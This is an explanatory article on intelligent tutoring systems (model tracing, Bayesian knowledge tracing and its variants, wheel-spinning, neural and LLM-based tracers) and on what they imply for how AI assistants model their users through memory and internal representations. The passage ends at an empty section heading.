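# Lessons from intelligent tutoring systems for AI assistants that model and adapt to their users

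## How tutoring systems and AI assistants model the people who use them

An intelligent tutoring system (a tutor, for short) is teaching software that follows a student's work step by step, gives feedback and hints, and chooses what comes next from an estimate of what the student knows. Researchers began building tutors in the late 1960s, and by the mid-2000s many American high schools were using one of them, the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, for about two lessons a week. General AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models and serve for many tasks besides learning. They have arrived at something similar by another route: they too hold information about the person and change their answers because of it. Whatever a system holds or infers about a person is its user model. (Tutoring researchers say "student model" or "learner model".)

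Tutoring researchers therefore began studying this problem several decades before AI assistants faced it. How much of their research applies to assistants depends on how each kind of system works.

### The parts of a tutor and its two loops

A standard intelligent tutoring system has four parts: a model of the subject, a model of the user, a set of teaching rules and an interface. The subject model takes the most work to build. In the Cognitive Tutors, a family of systems that a Carnegie Mellon University group started in 1983, it consists of production rules, which are if-then rules linking a goal to an action. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) gives an example from geometry in which, if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, the tutor sets a subgoal of proving their corresponding parts congruent. With enough of these rules, the software can solve every problem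 it sets, in the ways a teacher would expect of a student.

The user model records how likely the student is to have learned each skill. A skill, which the literature calls a "knowledge component", is one separately tracked unit of knowledge, such as finding a triangle's third angle. The teaching rules determine when to comment, give a hint or move on. The interface matters because the software can judge only what appears on the screen.

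VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* distinguishes steps from learning events. A step is an action in the interface that helps to complete the task, such as typing a line of algebra. A learning event happens in the student's head, where no program can observe it. A student who goes from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46 has taken one step, but has probably divided, got a long decimal and rounded it. The designers choose whether the tutor tracks one skill there or three. If they want it to catch rounding errors and give specific feedback on them, it has to track the smaller skills separately.

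In the standard account of what tutors do, which also comes from VanLehn's 2006 paper, they run two loops. The outer loop runs once per task and chooses the next problem. The inner loop runs once per step within a problem and gives feedback and hints. It can also update the user model, which the outer loop then uses. VanLehn claims that tutors built on very different software all behave roughly like this.

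Tutoring systems differ in when their inner loops give feedback and hints. Andes, a physics tutor, immediately colours each step green or red but gives a hint only if the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor does the same but also gives an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer. Sherlock, which trained technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics, interrupts only to block a step that would badly damage the equipment or seriously injure the trainee.

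### One step in a geometry tutor

Suppose a student using the geometry Cognitive Tutor has to find the third angle of a triangle whose other two angles are 50 and 60 degrees. The student types 110.

The program looks for a sequence of its production rules that would generate this entry, a technique Anderson and colleagues call model tracing. The correct rule (the three angles add up to 180 degrees) gives 70, so 110 doesn't match. Designers also write "buggy" rules, which reproduce common mistakes. If they have written one for adding the two known angles and forgetting to subtract the sum from 180, the entry matches it, and the student gets a message about that error. Otherwise, the student learns only that the answer is wrong.

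When the student asks for help, the program builds its hints from the correct path and fills in the details of the current problem. In the geometry tutor, a step can have up to seven levels of hints, and each click brings the next. The early levels point to the relevant part of the figure. Later ones state the theorem and show how it applies, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer or nearly gives it. Students can also click straight through to the last hint without reading the others, which researchers call hint abuse. The student then types 70, the tutor accepts it, and the problem continues.

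The tutor estimates whether the student can find a third angle using the first attempt at the step, not the final answer of 70. Because the first attempt was wrong, knowledge tracing, the method for updating such estimates after each answer, lowers the probability that the student had already learned the skill. The outer loop keeps choosing problems that exercise the skill until the estimate passes a mastery threshold, often 0.95.

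All of this requires someone to write the rules, the mistakes and the hints beforehand. *From Search as Learning to Converse for Learning* (Temperini, 2026) reports that this takes hundreds of expert hours for each hour of teaching, a figure from a 1999 review of the field.

### Where an assistant can hold a user model

An assistant can hold information about the user in the conversation, a stored memory, and the internal state of the language model, but it has no table of skills.

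An AI assistant's simplest source of information about a user is the conversation. When a user writes "I'm a nurse" or "I've never programmed before," that statement becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its answer. The user's word choice and the level of their questions are also evidence, though not offered as such. This information lasts only as long as the conversation unless the system saves it.

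Stored memory lasts, and the main assistants have all expanded it. ChatGPT's dates from April 2024. *Dreaming*, a 2026 OpenAI post, describes the original version as a list of notes that the system wrote during a chat, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In 2025 the company added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system around that process. As of late October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Users can read and correct a summary, but it does not include everything the system can draw on.

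Claude organizes its memory of a user into separate topics. It writes these as the user chats, and the user can open, edit or delete them. Memory is on by default for personal plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude remembering details such as the user's role and projects, the people in their life, their working style, and their technical preferences and coding style. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory unless the user opts in.

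Gemini can personalise its answers using past chats and the user's instructions. It can also use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube history if the user connects them. In November 2026, Google began releasing a page where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the page was officially for American adults on a Google AI plan, but also worked on a free account outside the United States.

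These are records of circumstances and preferences. None of the three companies describes anything like a tutoring system's estimate of how well the user has mastered each skill. The tests that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT's memory likewise measure whether the system carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current as time passes. A system could do well on all of them without recording how well the user understands statistics, for example.

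Most of what such a store holds was saved without the user asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from the older, note-based system. For 96% of the entries, a search for words such as "remember" and "store" found no request to save anything. The search would have missed requests worded differently, but 96% is too large a share for those to change the conclusion. About half of the entries (52%) held psychological information, a category that covered goals, feelings and beliefs as well as what the person knew. The entries about what the person knew are the closest thing in the data to a tutor's user model, but they are sentences with no probability attached.

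The remaining place for a model of the user is inside the language model. Each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, which may encode guesses about the user that appear nowhere in the text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a setup that makes such guesses visible. A user mentions something like lifting heavy weights at the gym, then asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. To fill in the box, the model has to pick a gender, occupation and religion for the user.

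Researchers usually look for these guesses with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from the model's internal numbers. Chen and colleagues did this with a Llama 2 chat model in 2024, and their probes recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. These accuracies can't establish that the model has an internal user model, because the role-played users' wording was enough to reveal their attributes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) ran a classifier on the same task using only counts of short sequences of words and letters, with no language model, and it did about as well as the probes. It scored 0.98 for age, the same as the probe, and 0.97 for education, where the probe scored 0.96. This result doesn't show that the model lacks a user model either.

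In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) looked for expertise, which is closer to what a tutor wants to know. They had Llama 3.3 play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues, with characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor, none of whom stated any credentials. A probe at layer 8 of the model's 80 identified which of four levels the partner had with an accuracy of 0.79. Predictions from surface features of the text reached only 0.32, against 0.25 for chance, so the wording objection is much weaker here.

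The study then tested whether the model used the information. It took the difference between the model's internal numbers for an expert partner and for a novice, added it at a chosen layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer. At layer 8, where expertise was easiest to read, almost none did (0.01 on a scale where 1 is full effect). At layer 36 the figure was 0.86. Some of that rise may be because a change made later passes through fewer layers, but random changes of the same size showed no comparable rise. So a probe can find an estimate of expertise at a layer where changing it has almost no effect. The study covers only one model and a small synthetic corpus written by a related model, and its results don't fully match those from other data. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes for users' demographics generally beat the baselines only in some of the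 *later* layers.

### What decides whether a method transfers

A tutoring system has a fixed subject, and its designers also restrict what students can do to make model tracing feasible. Inferring someone's plan from their actions is, in general, computationally very hard. Anderson and colleagues made it manageable by requiring each action to fit a path the program could interpret and by showing a menu when an action was ambiguous, though later versions let students leave the path for a while. A general assistant can't restrict its users this way. Language models remove part of the difficulty because they handle free text well, but they don't provide a list of skills against which to score what the person writes.

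Scoring a user's skill is hard for an assistant because it mostly sees requests, whereas a tutor sees attempts. A request for help with a regression is weak evidence of whether the person could have run it alone. Some of an assistant's work can be scored, such as code that passes or fails its tests, but the assistant often wrote the code, so the results reflect its ability rather than the user's.

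Whether a step is correct depends on the goal, even in technical subjects. In VanLehn's definition, a step is incorrect only if the tutor should say something about it to meet its current teaching objectives. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which of Sherlock's troubleshooting steps were right because one base put more weight on time and the other on the price of spare parts. A tutor's designers can settle such matters in advance because they know the goal is learning, but an assistant has to infer the user's goal. In SQL-Tutor, someone who asks for a query that joins two database tables is a student, and writing the query for them would defeat the purpose of the exercise. An assistant could get the same message, word for word, from that student or from an analyst who has a meeting in ten minutes and doesn't want to learn SQL.

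Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, take a position on what should survive the move to language models. Their subject is tutors that hold a conversation, and they sort the work under four verbs:

- *Keep* the two loops, maps of which concepts depend on which, knowledge tracing, and the programs that detect boredom or attempts to exploit the software.
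- *Change* how material and feedback come about, by generating them instead of drawing on a fixed library.
- *Center* what conversation makes possible, such as discussing meaning, giving students more say, and asking how they reached an answer.
- *Study* whether any of it works, with large randomised trials.

Older tutoring methods could choose the teaching move while a language model puts it into words. For example, when a student gives a wrong answer, knowledge tracing would estimate whether this was a slip by someone who knows the skill. If so, the language model would offer encouragement and ask what the student would change. If mastery looks unlikely, the model would ask the student to explain their reasoning. If several misconceptions are probable, the student would get a worked example and a closely guided parallel problem.

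The case for that arrangement rests largely on evidence that generative tutors are poor at inferring what a student knows. The evidence is real, but it predates the strongest models of late 2026, and the example is a design for which Vanacore and colleagues report no trial. Mishra (2026), in *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, argues for a different division of labour because the two technologies follow different logics. Tutoring systems would handle structured material where precision matters, and language models would serve as partners for open-ended exploration, where varied output is an advantage.

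Both proposals assume an educational setting. The "keep" list requires graded answers and a map of the subject, so the developer of a general assistant would need a source for both to use it.

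## Estimating what someone knows from graded answers

The Cognitive Tutors use a form of knowledge tracing called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon were using it in a programming tutor by the early 1990s. It is a variation on a procedure that Richard Atkinson published in 1972. Its input is a series of right and wrong answers, each labeled with the skill it exercised. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching materials on the subject, describes it as still the most widely used form of knowledge tracing at scale.

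### Four numbers for each skill

The model assumes that a student either has learned a skill or hasn't, with nothing in between, and that nobody who has learned a skill forgets it. The tutor can't see which of the two is true, so it keeps a probability. Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, define the four parameters that determine how this probability changes:

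- *Initial knowledge*, P(L₀), is the probability that the student had learned the skill before first having to use it, for example from reading the text.
- *Learning*, P(T), is the probability that a student who hasn't learned the skill will learn it at any one opportunity to use it.
- *Guess*, P(G), is the probability of a right answer from someone who hasn't learned the skill.
- *Slip*, P(S), is the probability of a wrong answer from someone who has.

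Designers estimate these values separately for each skill, using the records of earlier students. The values stay fixed while a new student works, and only the estimate of what that student knows changes.

After each answer the program makes two calculations. The first uses Bayes' theorem to ask how likely it is that this answer came from someone who knew the skill. If L is the estimate before the answer, the result after a right answer is

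$$L' = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}$$

and after a wrong one it is

$$L' = \frac{L \cdot S}{L \cdot S + (1-L)(1-G)}$$

The second calculation is the learning step. It allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill by practising it, whether the answer was right or wrong:

$$L_{next} = L' + (1-L')T$$

Suppose that for the skill of finding a triangle's third angle, initial knowledge is 0.30, learning 0.10, guess 0.20 and slip 0.10, and that the student's first answer is right. The probability of knowing the skill and not slipping is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability of not knowing it but guessing right is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. So the probability that the student knew the skill is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.69.

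| Answers so far | After Bayes' theorem | After the learning step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | | 0.30 |
| right | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| right, right | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| right, right, right | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| right, wrong | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| wrong | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A wrong second answer returns the estimate of the student's knowledge almost exactly to its starting value. A wrong answer after three right ones lowers the estimate only from 0.98 to 0.89, because by then a slip is the more likely explanation.

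The estimate also has a floor, which Van de Sande (2013) derived in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*. If every answer is wrong, the estimate settles where the learning step adds back exactly what each wrong answer takes away. With the values above, that is about 0.11.

### When practice stops

In Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor, each section of the course introduces a few rules, and the tutor treats each rule as a skill. Students complete a fixed set of exercises and then get extra ones until the estimate for every rule in the section reaches the mastery threshold of 0.95. In the example above, the estimate reaches 0.95 after three right answers, while a threshold of 0.90 would have ended practice after two.

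The amount of extra work varies a lot from student to student. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, followed 25 students through 40 required exercises. The students did 23 extra exercises on average, but one needed only 1 and another needed 49. An earlier study had found that students scored higher on tests when the tutor assigned extra exercises, which Corbett and Anderson call a minimal test of the method's validity. The test is minimal because more practice might have raised scores whichever students got it.

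The threshold applies to the probability of knowing a skill, which differs from the probability of getting an answer right. With the slip and guess values above, a student whose probability of knowing a skill is exactly 0.95 has a 0.865 chance of getting a step right. One of the Lisp exercises takes eight steps. If each step used a different rule at that level, the student would complete all eight without an error only about 31% of the time.

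Tutors usually score a request for a hint as a wrong first attempt, because the model treats a right answer as evidence that the student could do the step alone. A student who has seen the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, can copy it. If copied answers counted as right, a student could click through to the last hint on three problems in a row and reach an estimated 0.98 probability of knowing the skill without solving anything.

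The rule is crude, though, because the estimate for a student who knows the skill and only wants to check something falls from 0.69 to 0.30, just as it does for a student who was lost. *KT Learning Lab 1* describes a softer version from 2008, in which each parameter has one value for when the student asked for help and another for when they didn't. The guess and slip values were quite different in the two cases, but the model didn't predict students' answers any better.

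### Parameters that fit the data and make no sense

The four parameters have to come from data, and different values can fit the same data. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) gives three sets of values for one hypothetical skill. All three have a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05, but they differ greatly in initial knowledge and guessing. The last two columns below come from applying the model's equations to each set.

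| Initial knowledge | Guess | Predicted right on the first question | Predicted right on the second, if the first was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% | 95% |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 58% |

All three parameter sets predict that a class's average rate of correct answers will rise along the same curve from one question to the next, but they imply different stopping points for practice. Beck and Chang calculated that students need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under the first set and 32 under the last. They concluded that even large amounts of performance data can't determine the parameters without some prior belief about how people learn.

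Van de Sande explained where the ambiguity comes from. The class average at question j, counting the first question as zero, has the form

$$(1-S) - A(1-T)^j, \quad \text{where } A = (1-S-G)(1-P(L_0))$$

Guess and initial knowledge affect this curve only through A, so any two pairs of values with the same A produce the same curve. A is about 0.42 in all three of Beck and Chang's parameter sets.

However, a tutor has each student's own sequence of answers as well as the class averages, and the last column of the table shows that these sequences can be used to distinguish the three sets. If 95% of the students who got the first question right also get the second right, the first set is much closer to the truth than the third. Van de Sande therefore argues that fitting to individual answers removes the problem, provided that some are right and some wrong. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The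 Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, likewise hold that what Beck and Chang found was not an identifiability problem.

In practice the fitted values can still be absurd. Beck and Chang also fitted the model to a year of data from a tutor that listens to children read aloud. The data covered 360 children and about 1.95 million words, and they treated each of the 3,532 distinct words as a skill. Although their fitting method does use individual sequences, the fitted model implied that children would need 302 encounters to master "bought", 5,306 to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". About a quarter of the words had learning rates that low.

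To fix this, Beck and Chang started each word at typical parameter values and adjusted them to fit the data. This lowered the figures for the three words to 24, 16 and 15 encounters. It also made the estimates of initial knowledge more believable, because they now rose with a word's frequency in English, which explained 16% of their variation, up from 1%.

Predictions hardly changed. AUC, the usual measure, went from 0.614 to 0.620. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A developer who looked only at AUC would have seen almost no difference between a model that required 15 practices and one that required 22,313.

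If guess and slip add up to more than 1, a right answer lowers the estimate and a wrong answer raises it. To prevent this, Corbett and Anderson kept guess below 0.3 and slip below 0.1, and Baker, Corbett and Aleven later proposed keeping both below 0.5. Van de Sande showed that the learning rate also has to stay below 1 − S/(1 − G), where S is slip and G is guess. With guess, slip and learning all at 0.4, for example, the model meets the 0.5 limits, yet a wrong answer raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.64 because the learning step adds more than the mistake takes away.

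### Skills that are too broad and students who aren't average

Someone also has to decide what counts as one skill. Corbett and Anderson's first version of the programming tutor used the same four values for every rule, and its predictions correlated only 0.47 with students' accuracy across 158 steps. The next version gave each rule its own values and split some rules into separate skills, such as working with a simple list and working with a list inside another list. The correlation in a new class was 0.71. Because both changes were made at once, the study can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the rules.

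The fitted values are better evidence for the split. Corbett and Anderson divided the class in half by score on the final quiz and fitted the model to each half separately. For functions that build simple lists, estimated initial knowledge was about equal, at 0.73 for the high scorers and 0.76 for the low scorers. When the same functions had to handle lists within lists, it was 0.68 for the high scorers and 0.35 for the low scorers.

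Corbett and Anderson's explanation is that a student can get the early exercises right with a narrower rule than the one the tutor is meant to teach. Such a rule works on simple lists but fails on nested ones. A tutor that treated both kinds of list as one skill could raise its estimate to 0.95 on simple lists and then end practice too soon for the low scorers.

The tutor also treats every student as an average learner, because its four values come from a group. A slower student might have a true initial knowledge of 0.10 and a true learning rate of 0.02. If that student gives three right answers, the tutor uses the group values to estimate the student's knowledge at 0.98 and ends the practice. The student's own values would have given 0.92, which is below the threshold. The tutor underestimates fast learners, so they get practice they don't need.

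Test scores showed signs of this. If the threshold worked perfectly, students who passed it would know the material about equally well, and their earlier mistakes would not predict their test scores. In an earlier study that Corbett and colleagues describe, students' error rates in the tutor correlated −0.64 with their test scores after they had all reached "mastery". In the 1992 class, the number of exercises a student needed correlated −0.44 with the quiz score. Corbett and Anderson point out that other things could contribute. For example, the quiz used a different editing program, and students who learn slowly in the tutor may also study less for tests.

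To fix this, they gave each student four weights, one for each type of parameter. The program converts a group value to odds, multiplies the odds by the student's weight and converts the result back to a probability. With a weight of 2, for example, a learning rate of 0.10 becomes 0.18. When the team applied the weights to old data, predicted and actual test scores correlated at 0.51 among students who had reached mastery. The unweighted model had been insensitive to differences among these students.

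The program needs the weights while a student is still working, but it has to calculate them from that student's work. The 1994 study therefore estimated them from the errors each student made in the required exercises, before any extra practice began. An assistant would have the same problem with a new user, and less evidence to work from.

### Students who never reach the threshold

Bayesian knowledge tracing uses the same learning rate at every practice opportunity, so it implies that everyone will eventually learn the skill. At a rate of 0.10, a student who starts without the skill has a 35% chance of still lacking it after ten opportunities and a 4% chance after thirty. The model can't represent a student who is unable to learn the skill from this material, perhaps because of a gap in an earlier topic. A tutor that follows the threshold will give such a student problems indefinitely.

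Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named this wheel-spinning in 2013. They counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten opportunities without three right answers in a row. In *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared this definition with another and found that how common wheel-spinning is depends heavily on which one is used. Under the other definition, a student is wheel-spinning if the model's predicted chance of success is still well below its ceiling once the prediction for the next answer hardly depends on whether the current one is right or wrong.

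Zhang and colleagues applied both definitions to two sets of algebra data from MATHia, a commercial tutor built on the Cognitive Tutor, and to data from a geometry tutor. In the first algebra set, 6.6% of student–skill pairs were wheel-spinning by Beck and Gong's definition and 24.2% by the alternative. The figures were 0.56% and 2.2% in the second algebra set, and 10.2% and 13.2% in geometry. The two definitions also often identified different pairs. Of the pairs that met at least one definition, only 22% met both in the first algebra set, 14% in the second and 42% in geometry.

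Early detection looks easy under the alternative definition, partly because that definition comes from running knowledge tracing on the same right and wrong answers the detectors use. When a simple model used only the percentage of right answers so far, 93.5% of the pairs it flagged after four steps were wheel-spinning, and it caught 77.1% of all cases. Detectors generally did worse on Beck and Gong's definition, and on the second algebra set they missed nearly all the cases.

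A tutor that stops only when a student reaches a mastery threshold will keep giving problems to a student who isn't making progress. It needs a second stopping rule, so that after ten attempts without progress the student gets a different explanation, an easier topic or a teacher.

### Counting successes, and neural networks

*Performance Factors Analysis*, which Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger published in 2009, drops the hidden state of knowing or not knowing. It counts a student's earlier right answers (s) and wrong answers (f) on each skill that a question needs, and adds them up with weights:

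$$m = \sum_j (\beta_j + \gamma_j s_j + \rho_j f_j), \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

β reflects how easy skill j is, γ is the gain from each earlier success, and ρ is the gain (or loss) from each earlier failure. Suppose a question needs one skill, with β at −0.5, γ at 0.4 and ρ at 0.1. After three right answers, m is 0.7 and the predicted chance of another right answer is 67%. After two right answers and one wrong, the chance is 60%.

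The sum handles questions that need several skills at once, which the basic Bayesian model doesn't. But the counts ignore order, so a student who answers wrong, right, right has the same counts as one who answers right, wrong, right. With the values from the worked example, Bayesian knowledge tracing puts the first student at 0.83 and the second at 0.69, which seems more sensible for someone who is learning.

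Neither Bayesian knowledge tracing nor Performance Factors Analysis has a large advantage in prediction. Baker, Gowda and Salamin (2018), in *Modeling the Learning That Takes Place Between Online Assessments*, compared them on 298 students' work in a sixth-grade mathematics course in the United Arab Emirates. The AUC was 0.677 for knowledge tracing and 0.665 for Performance Factors Analysis.

A third model, designed for that course, scored 0.699. Students watched videos between sets of problems and got no feedback until they finished a set, so the model applied the learning step once per set instead of after every answer. It also gave each problem its own guess and slip values. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, and differences in difficulty between problems could account for much of the gain.

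*Deep Knowledge Tracing*, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four parameters of Bayesian knowledge tracing with a neural network. The network reads a student's answers one at a time and carries forward a long list of numbers that summarises them. It uses that list to predict the student's answer to any question in the course. Because all the questions share one network, a right answer about fractions can change the prediction for a question about percentages. Bayesian knowledge tracing can't do that, so *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* left it out of a comparison.

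The first results clearly improved on Bayesian knowledge tracing, and two replies followed in 2016. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer argued that the comparison had used the simplest version of the older model. When they extended it to account for factors such as differences in general ability between students, it performed about as well as the network. Wilson and colleagues made a similar case for extended versions of item response theory, the family of models behind many standardised tests, which compares a student's ability with a question's difficulty.

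Baker and colleagues accepted the first of these replies. They didn't test Deep Knowledge Tracing because, they said, it performs about as well as variants of the Bayesian model and has no interpretable parameters. They concede that other methods predict answers within a tutor better than the classic version of the Bayesian model does.

Reported scores for neural models can also be too high, because many datasets list a question that needs two skills as two rows with the same answer. A network can then use the answer in the first row to predict the second. Badran (2025) measured this leakage in widely used tracing models and proposed a way to block it. Bayesian knowledge tracing avoids the problem because it handles each skill separately.

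The argument is partly about what the estimate is for. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines knowledge tracing as predicting whether future answers will be right. By that measure, a network that doesn't represent skills at all can score highest. But a tutor needs an estimate for each skill if it has to decide when to stop practice or tell a teacher which topic a student is stuck on. Improving prediction by a point or two also may not help students learn more.

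### Language models as tracers

A language model can also predict whether a student's next answer will be right when prompted with the student's earlier questions and results. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues tested this in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026), using data from an online mathematics platform. They gave each model a student's first ten results and had it predict the next forty, one at a time, adding the real result to the history after each prediction. The test covered 1,600 students, none of whom appeared in the training data.

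| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team's own tracing model | trained on other students' answers | 72.8% |
| Self-attentive tracing model | trained on other students' answers | 72.7% |
| Deep Knowledge Tracing | trained on other students' answers | 71.8% |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | trained on other students' answers | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | prompt only | 66.5% |
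| Qwen2.5 7B | prompt only | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | prompt only | 58.6% |
| Llama 1B | prompt only | 33.5% |

Students in the test got 66.5% of the questions right, so always predicting a right answer would have been 66.5% accurate. None of the prompted language models beat that. The last figure in the table is low mainly because the small Llama model often failed to reply in the required format, which counted as a wrong prediction.

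The team, most of whom work for the education company Eedi, concludes that specialised tracing models beat language models, but their table suggests that training data mattered more than the type of model. The tracing models were trained on 512,000 answers that other students gave to the same set of questions. The prompted models had only one student's history, with no data on which questions most students get wrong. When the team trained the smallest language model on the same data as the tracing models, its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 71.0%, less than two points behind the best model.

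The prompted models were also small and cheap, and much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. We don't yet know how well a current frontier model would do at this task. The study left out Bayesian knowledge tracing, so it doesn't show whether that classic method would have beaten the prompted models.

Serving 100,000 students for a year, with forty predictions each, would cost less than $2 with a tracing model, about $1,200 with Gemini and about $2,300 with GPT-4o-mini. The ratios are large, but even $2,300 is only about two cents per student, which few companies would notice. The study's largest figures, nearly $25,000 a year and 55 minutes per student, come from running a Qwen model one prediction at a time on a four-core machine with no graphics processor, a setup nobody would use to deploy a language model.

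The team's own model used the text of each question and of the misconceptions behind its wrong answers, which a language model had converted into numbers beforehand. It scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the self-attentive model, which identified questions only by their ID numbers. The text apparently adds very little when thousands of students have answered the same questions. It might add more for a question that nobody has answered before, which is the usual situation for an assistant, but the study didn't test that.

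### What an assistant would need

The amount of data is not the main obstacle. *KT Learning Lab 1* gives rules of thumb from a simulation study by Slater and Baker, *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*. Records from as few as 25 students with three problems per skill can be enough if learning rates are low and it's acceptable to declare mastery two or three problems too early or too late. More precise decisions may take 250 students. Interpreting the parameters, for example to find skills with an unusually high slip rate, takes 250 students with six problems each.

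The list of skills is harder to get. Bayesian knowledge tracing needs experts to label every problem with the skill it exercises, according to *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*. A language model could propose the labels, but Corbett and Anderson had to revise theirs after seeing where students' errors differed from the predictions, even though they covered only the opening sections of one programming course.

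An assistant also needs the person to attempt the same skill repeatedly, each time before seeing the answer. This happens when it runs a vocabulary drill, quizzes someone for a licensing exam, or sets programming exercises that the person solves alone and a test suite marks. In these sessions the classic method could work much as it does in a tutor, including the rule that asking for help counts as an error. Outside them, that rule would produce badly wrong estimates, because it would count every request to run a regression as evidence that the person can't do it.

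Marking adds another source of error when the assistant judges free-text answers itself. Beck and Chang's reading tutor marked unreliably because its speech recogniser often accepted words that children had misread, so the model's guess rate had to be about 0.53. With that guess rate and a slip rate of 0.05, a first right answer in the worked example raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.49 instead of 0.69, and reaching 0.95 takes six right answers in a row instead of three. A developer can measure an assistant's marking errors against human markers and set the guess and slip rates accordingly.

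## Estimating what someone knows from conversation

Most people who use an assistant never answer a graded question. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) points out that ordinary chats also begin without any record of what the person has learned. The assistant therefore has to estimate what they know from the dialogue.

Suppose someone writes, "My p-value is 0.03, so there's a 97% chance the drug works. How do I put that in the abstract?" The vocabulary suggests some contact with statistics, but this is weak evidence because people pick up or paste terms from whatever they are reading. The kind of question they ask can be stronger evidence. Someone who asks what a p-value is probably knows less than someone who asks how it behaves in small samples.

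If a user writes that a p-value of 0.03 means a 97% chance that a drug works, that error is the best evidence in the message of what they know. A p-value is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the drug had no effect. An assistant can also use what people say about themselves and, if the interface records it, how they type.

Few language-model tutors turn such evidence into an explicit estimate. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of these tutors, only 20 of which modelled the learner explicitly. In 14 of those, the tutor used the learner model to choose what to do next.

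### Treating each exchange as a small test

When a tutor asks a question in a dialogue and the student replies, the reply is right or wrong even if nobody marks it. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, used this to bring knowledge tracing to conversation. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a whole dialogue, summarises each turn, and labels each student reply as right, wrong or not applicable.
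2. GPT-4o labels the skills that each turn requires, using the Common Core, a set of American school standards. It first picks from 11 broad domains of mathematics, then from narrower groups within them, then from the individual standards.
3. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on the labelled dialogues, reads the conversation up to the tutor's latest question. For each skill the question needs, it gives a probability that the student has mastered it. The average of these is the predicted chance of a right reply.

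They tested it on two sets of mathematics dialogues. One had 153 chats between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's GPT-4-based tutor. The other had 2,823 dialogues in which crowd workers tutored students simulated by GPT-3.5.

| Method | Real students: accuracy | Real students: AUC | Simulated students: accuracy | Simulated students: AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict the more common result | 57.8% | 0.50 | 52.6% | 0.50 |
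| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 51.0% | 0.53 | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| Deep Knowledge Tracing | 52.6% | 0.53 | 59.9% | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 58.0% | 0.66 | 68.4% | 0.77 |

The fine-tuned model did best with both real and simulated students, but with real students it was hardly more accurate than always predicting a correct reply. The better results for simulated students are weak evidence about people, and Scarlatos and colleagues think the simulated students are unlikely to behave like real ones.

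More data might not help much. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.65 for the same method on about thirteen times as many dialogues, 1,966 in all, with real students from the Eedi mathematics platform.

GPT-4o's labels would be less reliable in a live conversation. Three former mathematics teachers checked its marks in 30 dialogues and accepted 93% of them, but GPT-4o had seen each whole dialogue, including the tutor's next remark, which often shows whether the reply was right. On the last reply of each dialogue, where no remark follows, its accuracy was only 76%. An assistant that marks replies during a conversation never has a later remark to go on. If 24% of marks are wrong in either direction, the first reply marked right raises the worked example's estimate only to 0.52. Newer models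 probably mark better than GPT-4o did.

### Knowledge and difficulty

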